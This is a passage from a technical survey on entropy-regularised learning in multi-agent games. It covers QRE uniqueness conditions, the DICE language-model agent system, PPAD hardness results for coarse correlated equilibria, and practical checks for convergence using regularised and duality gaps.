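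Sun and colleagues also tested two settings beyond random one-state games. Five players on a ring, with ten actions each and a random zero-sum game on every edge, converged at moderate temperatures with a fairly small Nash gap, but higher temperatures widened the gap. A random Markov game with three players, five actions each and five states behaved much like the one-state games. The theorem does not cover Markov games, and Sun and colleagues leave that extension to future work.

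### Comparing entropy with the players' influence

The number of players is a crude measure of how strongly they affect one another. The proof that a zero-sum game has one QRE suggests a finer one. For two QREs π and π′ of any one-state game, the same steps give

τ Σ_i [KL(π_i‖π_i′) + KL(π_i′‖π_i)] = Σ_i ⟨Q_i − Q_i′, π_i − π_i′⟩.

The left side is at least τ Σ_i ‖π_i − π_i′‖₁² by Pinsker's inequality. Let L_c be the smallest number such that the right side is at most L_c Σ_i ‖π_i − π_i′‖₁² for any two sets of policies. If τ is larger than L_c, the two QREs must be identical.

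In a zero-sum game the right side cancels, so L_c is zero and every positive temperature works. In the matching game L_c is ½, which is the true threshold. These two cases show that shared interests can create the coupling, although Xie and colleagues describe a game with L_c = 0 as fully cooperative. In their example with payoffs of 1 and 0.7, L_c is 0.425, well above the temperature of 0.261 at which the extra equilibria disappear.

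Xie and colleagues extend this condition to discounted Markov games in which each agent has private information and all agents see a shared record, such as a chat. Temperatures can differ by agent and situation, and the equilibrium is unique if the smallest one exceeds L_c. KL mirror descent then converges exponentially if the gradients change smoothly and no action's probability comes too close to zero.

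In long games, agents affect each other's rewards far into the future, so the required temperature can be very large. A simpler criterion in the same paper requires a temperature above N(2−γ)R/(2(1−γ)²), for N agents with rewards of size at most R. With two agents, R = 1 and γ = 0.99, that is 10,100. The main condition is also conservative, according to Xie and colleagues, who treat it as a design principle.

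### Cooperating language-model agents

The DICE system has a coordinator that sends short messages to three language models, which answer independently, and then combines their answers. In one version, DICE-PC, the models' weights stay frozen, and each agent picks decoding settings, such as the sampling temperature, from a softmax of learned Q-values. The other version, DICE-FT, fine-tunes the models with a clipped policy-gradient step that approximates the KL mirror update.

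Xie and colleagues tested DICE on eleven benchmarks of reasoning, planning, information gathering and coordination. On the six reasoning and planning benchmarks, DICE-PC beat the best prompting method using models of the same size by 4.3 percentage points on average. DICE-FT beat the best multi-agent fine-tuning method of the same size by 8.5 points. DICE-PC also selects the best of eight joint attempts, and a separate comparison measures how much this selection contributes.

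| Average accuracy on six benchmarks | One attempt | Selecting among several |
|---|---|---|
| Single model | 76.4% | 77.9% |
| Three agents, fixed settings | 78.5% | 79.4% |
| DICE-PC | 79.8% | 81.2% |

The learned coordination itself is therefore worth 1.3 points on a single attempt.

The clearest evidence that entropy helps comes from a text version of the cooperative card game Hanabi, in which two models were frozen and only a small decision layer was trained. DICE-PC scored 18.7, against 14.3 without entropy. Multiplying the temperatures by four lowered the score to 15.4, so here, too, extra stability reduced performance.

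Xie and colleagues estimated L_c directly only in this game, and report that the smallest temperature exceeded L_c by 0.074. This is hard to reconcile with their default schedule, whose lowest temperature is 0.01, because L_c cannot be negative. Estimating L_c on the large benchmarks would take too much computation, so they tracked the policies' drift in KL divergence instead. They note that low drift is necessary but not sufficient for the condition, so the gains don't show that the agents had a unique equilibrium to converge to.

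### Players who fear the worst

Another way to get a unique equilibrium is to change how players evaluate uncertainty. A risk-averse player guards against the possibility that its opponent's policy is somewhat different from what it expects. Zhang and Mazumdar (2025), in *Convergent Q-Learning for Infinite-Horizon General-Sum Markov Games through Behavioral Economics*, combine this with a regulariser. In a matrix game with payoff matrix R_i, player i maximises

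min over p of { π_iᵀR_i p + D(p, π_−i) } − εν(π_i).

An imaginary adversary replaces the opponent's policy π_−i with the worst policy p, but the penalty D is large when p is far from π_−i. The function ν can be negative entropy, in which case ε acts as the temperature.

A two-player game then becomes a four-player game, with one adversary for each original player. Each adversary's payoff is the negative of its player's, so the matrices R_i cancel in the sum that determines uniqueness, leaving only the regulariser and the penalty. For instance, if D is (c/2)‖p − π_−i‖² and ν is negative entropy, the equilibrium is unique whenever ε exceeds c/4, however large the payoffs are. With an ordinary QRE, doubling the payoffs would double the temperature needed for uniqueness.

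Strong enough entropy regularisation always makes the equilibrium unique. In the matching game, the label-swapping argument still applies, so this equilibrium is the even mixture, in which the players do not coordinate.

For discounted Markov games, Zhang and Mazumdar propose a form of Q-learning that solves for this equilibrium in every state. It needs both players' Q-tables, so it is not independent learning. Their convergence theorem limits the discount factor to at most

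α / (α + 2L(√|A_1| + √|A_2|)),

where α measures the curvature of the regulariser and the penalty, and L bounds how fast D grows with distance. The theorem also assumes that D is a metric that obeys the triangle inequality, and these conditions conflict. If D is strictly convex in its first argument, the midpoint m of two policies x and y satisfies D(m, x) + D(m, y) < D(x, y), which violates the triangle inequality. Even if D need not be symmetric, α can be at most √2·L, so with two actions each the theorem covers discount factors only up to 0.2. The uniqueness result for matrix games does not depend on any of this.

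### What the hardness results rule out

In each of these results, uniqueness requires strong regularisation. Complexity theory explains why nobody has found a fast method that works at low temperatures in every game.

The relevant class of problems is PPAD. In its model problem, you are given a huge directed graph, in which every node has at most one incoming and one outgoing edge, and one endpoint, and the task is to find another. Another endpoint must exist, but no known method is much better in the worst case than following the path step by step. A problem is PPAD-hard if a fast algorithm for it would solve every problem in the class quickly. Finding a Nash equilibrium of a two-player general-sum matrix game is PPAD-hard, and Deng and colleagues showed that adding states leaves the problem in the same class.

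Linear programming finds a CCE of a matrix game quickly, but finding a stationary CCE of a Markov game is PPAD-hard, even with two players, a discount factor of ½ and a constant error. Daskalakis, Golowich and Zhang (2022) proved this in *The Complexity of Markov Equilibrium in Stochastic Games*. A stationary CCE has one fixed rule per state for drawing all players' actions. The proof uses games in which only one player acts in each state, so there is nothing to correlate and a stationary CCE is a Nash equilibrium.

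*The Complexity of Computing Coarse Correlated Equilibria in Markov Games* (Farina, Kontogiannis and colleagues, 2026) proves that computing a coarse correlated equilibrium (CCE) remains hard when one player controls all the transitions, both players affect the rewards and each has two actions. In such games a CCE need not reduce to a Nash equilibrium, so the hardness does not depend on that reduction.

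*Independent no-regret learning.* A CCE can also be a list of policy sets, one per training round, from which the players draw one at random before play. Independent learners with low regret produce such a list. Dylan Foster, Noah Golowich and Sham Kakade proved in 2023 that finding a list of reasonable length is PPAD-hard in finite-horizon games, even for a central computer that knows the whole game.

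The idea is to repeat a hard matrix game for H rounds. Suppose a list of T policy profiles forms a CCE with error ε. After roughly log(T)/ε² rounds, a player who deviates can work out from its opponent's actions which profile is in use, and then play a best reply. If H is much larger than that and the player still gains nothing, some profile must be close to a Nash equilibrium of the matrix game in some round.

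Yorulmaz and colleagues extended this argument to discounted games in September 2026. Assuming that the graph problem behind PPAD takes exponential time, they show that for every fixed discount factor, no polynomial-time algorithm can find such a list of polynomial length once the required error is small enough. The required error has to be small because discounting gives later rounds little weight. With γ = 0.9, a reward in round 100 counts for only 0.00003 of its face value.

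The same paper also gives an algorithm for independent learners that comes close to this limit in theory. Every player runs an optimistic mirror descent update in every state, with a slightly smoothed entropy. The step sizes grow from the first round of the game to the last, because the other players' changing policies alter how often play reaches each state. If early policies change slowly, the frequency with which play reaches later states also changes slowly, and low regret in each state adds up to low regret overall.

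After T episodes of a game with H rounds, the error of the average play is of order T^(−3/(3H+1)), even against deviations that use the whole history. In a discounted game, the players stop each episode once the remaining rewards are negligible. The number of episodes sufficient for error ε is then quasi-polynomial, with an exponent that grows like the logarithm of 1/ε.

That is still far from practical. With γ = 0.9 and a target error of 0.1, the cut-off comes after 51 rounds. Even if the constant in the bound were 1, it would require about 10⁶⁶ episodes. The algorithm did better in four small games, where its error fell steadily over 1,000 episodes with exact Q-values. A version that learns from sampled play also improved, but used 500 episodes for each policy update.

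### Why a low temperature is no way out

A low-temperature QRE is an approximate Nash equilibrium, because each player's entropy bias is at most τ log|A_i|/(1−γ). A method that quickly found low-temperature QREs in every game would therefore do the same for approximate Nash equilibria.

In two-player games with n actions per player and payoffs between 0 and 1, the difficulty of finding a QRE depends on τ. Aviad Rubinstein (2016) showed that, under the same assumption about PPAD, there is a fixed error ε* below which no polynomial-time algorithm can approximate a Nash equilibrium in every game. A QRE with τ below ε*/log n approximates a Nash equilibrium with error below ε*, so finding one is also hard. Above τ = ½, the contraction argument shows that plain regularised learning converges quickly. The hardness argument does not settle the range in between.

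Lowering the temperature gradually does not help either, because the last stages still have to solve the hard problem. A cleverer update rule does not avoid the difficulty, because a computer could simulate the learners, and their fast convergence would then give a fast algorithm for the hard problem. The hardness results do not rule out fast convergence in particular games, including the random ones that Sun and colleagues tried, or in whole classes of games with helpful structure.

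### What averaged play achieves

Players in a general-sum game can reach a CCE efficiently if they may use shared randomness and policies that change over time. In a matrix game, it is enough for every player to have low regret. In a finite-horizon Markov game, the standard method is V-learning, in which every player runs a bandit algorithm for each state and round and uses its reward plus its estimate of the next state's value as feedback.

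No player needs a table of joint actions. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) explains that the number of samples grows with the size of the largest action set, not with the product of all the players' action-set sizes.

V-learning avoids the hardness result because it returns a different kind of policy, one that depends on the history of play. To play this policy, the players jointly draw a past visit to their current state and use their policies from that visit. They repeat this in each new state, with the draw depending on what came before. The joint draws require a common source of random numbers throughout. Yorulmaz and colleagues add that V-learning does not guarantee low regret during training, so a player may do badly while it learns.

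If shared random numbers are also available during training, a decentralised algorithm by Daskalakis, Golowich and Zhang finds, in polynomial time, a simpler CCE whose rule for drawing actions depends only on the state and the round. Convergence can be faster with exact values and more coordination. Weichao Mao and co-authors proved in 2024 that the error can fall like 1/T, up to logarithmic factors, in general-sum Markov games with full information.

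Whether a CCE can be found efficiently can depend on how much the players are allowed to remember. Farina and colleagues note that ordinary no-regret learning finds one efficiently in games where one player controls the transitions. The players draw one training round at the start and use the policies from that round for the rest of play. If they instead have to draw afresh in every state from a fixed rule, finding a CCE of the same game becomes PPAD-hard.

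## Checking that a run has converged

Convergence theorems don't cover most practical runs, because the step sizes they allow are often too small to use and many games lack the structure that the proofs need. Checking convergence in these runs requires measuring how far the policies are from equilibrium.

### A player's regularised gain from deviating

The theorems for zero-sum games bound the KL divergence between the QRE and the current policies, which nobody can compute without knowing the QRE. A player's gain from deviating is easier to measure. Take a matrix game and hold the other players' policies fixed, so that player i has fixed Q-values Q_i. As the derivation of the softmax fixed point showed, any policy falls short of the best regularised payoff by τ times its KL divergence from the softmax. A player that now plays π_i could therefore gain exactly

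τ KL(π_i‖softmax(Q_i/τ)),

with its entropy counted as part of its payoff. Cen and colleagues and Sun and colleagues both use this identity in their proofs, and take the largest gain of any player as the distance from a QRE. In a two-player zero-sum game, the sum of the two gains is the regularised duality gap. Each player can compute its own gain from its policy, its Q-values and τ.

If both players mix evenly in the running example at τ = 1, the row player's Q-values are (0.5, 0), and their softmax is (0.622, 0.378). The KL divergence of the even mixture from this softmax is 0.031. The column player's Q-values are (−0.5, 0), which give the same divergence, so the regularised gap is 0.062. The ordinary duality gap is 0.5, about eight times as large.

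| Policies (p, q) | Regularised gap at τ = 1 | Duality gap |
|---|---|---|
| Even mixture (0.5, 0.5) | 0.062 | 0.5 |
| QRE (0.489, 0.391) | 0 | 0.195 |
| Nash equilibrium (0.4, 0.4) | 0.040 | 0 |

A researcher should report both the regularised gap and the duality gap. The regularised gap measures whether the algorithm has reached the QRE, where it is zero even though the players are still exploitable. The duality gap measures how much the players can lose to a best reply, but on its own a duality gap of 0.195 could mean either that the run hasn't converged or that it has converged at too high a temperature.

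Regularised gaps at different temperatures are not comparable, because each temperature defines a different objective. The even mixture, for example, has a regularised gap of 0.062 at τ = 1, 0.363 at τ = 0.1 and 0.486 at τ = 0.01. Comparisons across temperatures should therefore use the duality gap.

Under bandit feedback, the Q-values are estimates, and their noise makes the measured gain from deviating too large on average. At τ = 0.1, a player whose two actions are equally good and equally likely has nothing to gain, but if its estimate of the difference in their values is off by 0.1, the measured gain is 0.012. The estimates should also come from fresh play, because a regularised learner's policy is close to a softmax of its own past estimates, and checking it against those estimates can give a small gap even when they are wrong.

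The size of the latest policy change is a poor measure of either gap, because each regularised update moves the log-ratios between action probabilities only a fraction ητ of the way to their softmax values. With η = τ = 0.01 and a uniform starting policy, the row player's first update changes its probability by about 0.001, which could be mistaken for convergence even though the duality gap is 0.5. Dividing the change in the log-ratios by ητ corrects for the small step.

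### Why small gaps in every state are not enough

In a Markov game, the same formula applies in each state if Q_i is the soft Q-function of the current policies. It then gives the player's gain from changing its policy in that state for one round only. Let k be the largest such gain in any state. By deviating permanently, a player can gain at least k from the state where the one-round gain is k, and at most k/(1−γ) from any state, because it can gain no more than k per round. *Global linear convergence of entropy-regularized softmax policy gradient beyond tabular MDPs* (Chen, Šiška and Szpruch, 2026) uses a similar bound for a single agent. *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2020) shows that a policy's shortfall is exactly τ/(1−γ) times its average KL divergence from the optimal regularised policy, over the states it visits. But finding that optimal policy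 means solving the whole single-agent problem.

The learner's value table usually lags behind its policies, and the gap in each state is then computed for the wrong game. In the earlier example, play moves from state X to state Y if both players choose their second actions, and γ = 0.5. Suppose the players have learned to play Y correctly, but their table still gives Y a value of 0 instead of 2. With that table, the game in X is the plain running example, which the players solve by choosing their first actions with probability 0.4, so the gap in each state is zero. With the correct value of Y, however, the row player can earn 0.8 in X by always choosing its second action, and the column player can hold it to 0.2 by always choosing its first, so the true duality gap is 0.6.

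A check therefore has to cover the value table too. Zhang, whose ARTD algorithm the section on sampled play described, gives a bound for two-player zero-sum games with rewards between 0 and 1. A table w, with entries between 0 and 1, estimates each state's equilibrium value multiplied by 1−γ. In state s, it defines a matrix game with the payoffs

M_s(a, b) = (1−γ) r(s, a, b) + γ Σ_s′ P(s′|s, a, b) w(s′).

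The *local gap* is the largest duality gap of the current policies in any of these matrix games. The *Bellman residual* is the largest difference, over all states, between w(s) and the value of the game M_s. The bound is

duality gap ≤ (2/(1−γ)²) · (local gap + Bellman residual).

For the proof, let ε be the sum in the second bracket. If the column player keeps its policy, one round of the row player's best reply, followed by the values in w, is worth at most w + ε in every state. A second round adds at most γε, a third γ²ε, and so on, so the best reply is worth at most w + ε/(1−γ). Likewise, if the row player keeps its policy, the column player's best reply leaves the row player with at least w − ε/(1−γ). These two bounds differ by 2ε/(1−γ), and dividing by 1−γ converts this to the original scale.

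If w holds ordinary values, without the factor 1−γ, the multiplier on the sum of the local gap and the residual is 2/(1−γ). In the example, the local gap is 0 and the residual is 2, so the bound is 8, while the true gap is 0.6. The bound holds for any table w, so the lagging table can be replaced with the actual values of the current policies. The local gap then becomes 0.6, the residual 0.06 and the bound 2.64. A small bound guarantees that the policies are near equilibrium, but they may be near equilibrium even when the bound is large. With γ = 0.9, guaranteeing a gap of at most 0.1 requires the local gap and the residual to sum to at most 0.005 in ordinary units.

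If w equals the equilibrium values, the residual is zero. Chen-Yu Wei and co-authors prove the bound for this case, with the same multiplier of 2/(1−γ). The equilibrium values are unknown during a run, so this version is more useful in proofs than in practice.

Errors in later rounds can matter even more in the finite-horizon bounds. For networked zero-sum games, Ma bounds the Nash gap by the sum of three terms: the regularised gaps of the individual rounds, a term for how far the policies in later rounds are from the QRE, and the entropy bias. The second term contains the square root of each KL divergence. With three players and five rounds, this term can reach 7.3 when the divergence is 10⁻⁴ in every round. The divergence must fall to 10⁻⁸ to bring the term down to about 0.07.

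### Freezing the other players

The most direct check computes the gain itself. If all the other players keep their policies fixed, one player faces an ordinary Markov decision process, and a standard method solves it:

1. Average the rewards and transition probabilities over the other players' frozen policies.
2. Start with V = 0 in every state and repeatedly replace V(s) with the largest value, over the player's own actions, of the averaged reward plus γ times the expected V of the next state. This is value iteration.
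3. Compute the value of the player's current policy in the same process, and subtract it from the result of step 2.
4. Repeat for every player. In a two-player zero-sum game, add the two gains in each state and take the largest sum.

With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.9, 88 sweeps bring the error in V below 0.001. In the example above, the row player's policy earns 0.56 from X and its best reply earns 0.8, a gain of 0.24. The column player's gain is 0.36, so the two gains sum to the true gap of 0.6. The regularised gap uses the best regularised payoff, τ log Σ_a exp(·/τ), in place of the maximum in step 2. It also adds the opponent's entropy term to the rewards if the learning objective contains that term.

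This check needs the rules of the game and a table of states. In larger games, researchers instead train a learner against the frozen policies, which gives only a lower bound on the true gain, as in the NashDreamer tests. In *Approximate Exploitability*, Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020) combined tree search with a neural network to estimate this gain, and tested the method where the exact answer was known. For random play in Leduc poker, the exact duality gap is 4.74. Their method gave 4.72 with a table and 4.07 with a network.

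The quality of the bound depends on the method and the opponent. In a simplified form of two-player Texas hold'em, Timbers and colleagues compared their learned method with an older search method built for poker. Against a player that always calls, the older method found a gain of 2.31 out of a possible 2.33, while the learned method found only 1.61. Against random play, the learned method found 8.71 out of 8.80 and the older one 5.69. It is therefore worth running more than one method and reporting the largest gain.

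*Beyond Reasoning* (2025) tested Solly, a program that learned Liar's Poker by self-play, by training a separate opponent for each seat in a small three-player version of the game. The trained opponent's winnings fell to about 0.25 units per round against the more advanced checkpoints. Such a fall is good evidence of progress if every checkpoint faces an opponent with the same training budget.

Matches between two programs are not a substitute for measuring the duality gap. Timbers and colleagues trained a policy-gradient agent to play Leduc poker, and it lost to a near-equilibrium policy by only 0.72 per game, but its duality gap was 4.78, slightly worse than that of random play.

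### What a flat training reward does not show

A reward curve shows what the players earned against each other, but not what they could have earned by deviating. In the running example, suppose the column player plays its equilibrium policy and the row player always chooses its first action. The row player earns 0.2 per round, so its reward curve is flat at the value of the game. But the column player could make the row player lose 1 per round by switching to its second action, so the duality gap is 1.2.

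In a symmetric zero-sum game, the average reward of two identical copies is always zero. Two copies that always play rock in rock-paper-scissors tie every game, so their reward curve is flat. A reward averaged over whole cycles can also be flat while the policies keep cycling. In a common-interest game, the reward measures how well the players do together, but a flat curve may mean they have settled on a poor convention.

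### Symptoms, causes and remedies

| Symptom | Likely cause | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The policies cycle, and the cycles grow or never shrink | The step size is too large for τ, or the update has no optimism | Reduce η, or use OMWU |
| The policies are stable and the regularised gap is near zero, but the duality gap persists | Temperature bias | Lower τ in stages, or move the reference policy |
| Play is nearly uniform in every state | τ is too large for the payoffs | Lower τ, unless uniform play is itself an equilibrium |
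| The policies drift slowly although the local gaps are small | The values lag behind the policies | Check the Bellman residual; keep running, or re-evaluate the current policies |
| Different starting policies lead to different limits | The game has several QREs | Use a reference policy that favours one of them, or raise τ and accept less precise play |
| The average policies are good but the current ones are poor | Low regret combined with cycling | Use the average policies if they fit in a table; otherwise add entropy and optimism |

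A run that starts close to the QRE can look converged for hundreds of rounds while its cycles slowly grow. In the running example, with the simple update at τ = 0.1 and η = 0.2, an error of 0.001 in the log-odds takes about 500 rounds to reach 0.1. Recording the largest gap over a long window, instead of the latest gap, keeps a briefly small gap within a cycle from being mistaken for convergence.

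Halving τ and continuing to train tests for temperature bias. If bias is causing the remaining duality gap, the gap should settle at about half its old level, as it does at low temperatures in the running example. The run needs time to settle again because learning is slower at the lower temperature. In Ma's experiments, a run counts as settled at the first measurement within 5% of the final plateau. This rule is usable once the curve has been flat for some time.

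A near-uniform policy may already have converged, and the Q-values can be used to check this. At a QRE, the log-ratio of two actions' probabilities equals the difference in their Q-values divided by τ. At τ = 10 in the running example, the row player's softmax probability for its first action stays between 0.45 and 0.57 whatever the column player does, so more training won't make its play much less uniform.

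When a game has several equilibria, training can also look like a cycle or a drift. Xie and colleagues describe groups of language-model agents that switch back and forth between conventions, or move from one to another as training goes on. A good way to detect several equilibria is to train from several starting points and then pair players from different runs. In a zero-sum matrix game, players from converged runs at the same τ should do as well against each other as against their original opponents, because the QRE is unique. In the matching game at a low temperature, players from runs that reached different QREs rarely match, although each run passes every other check in this section.
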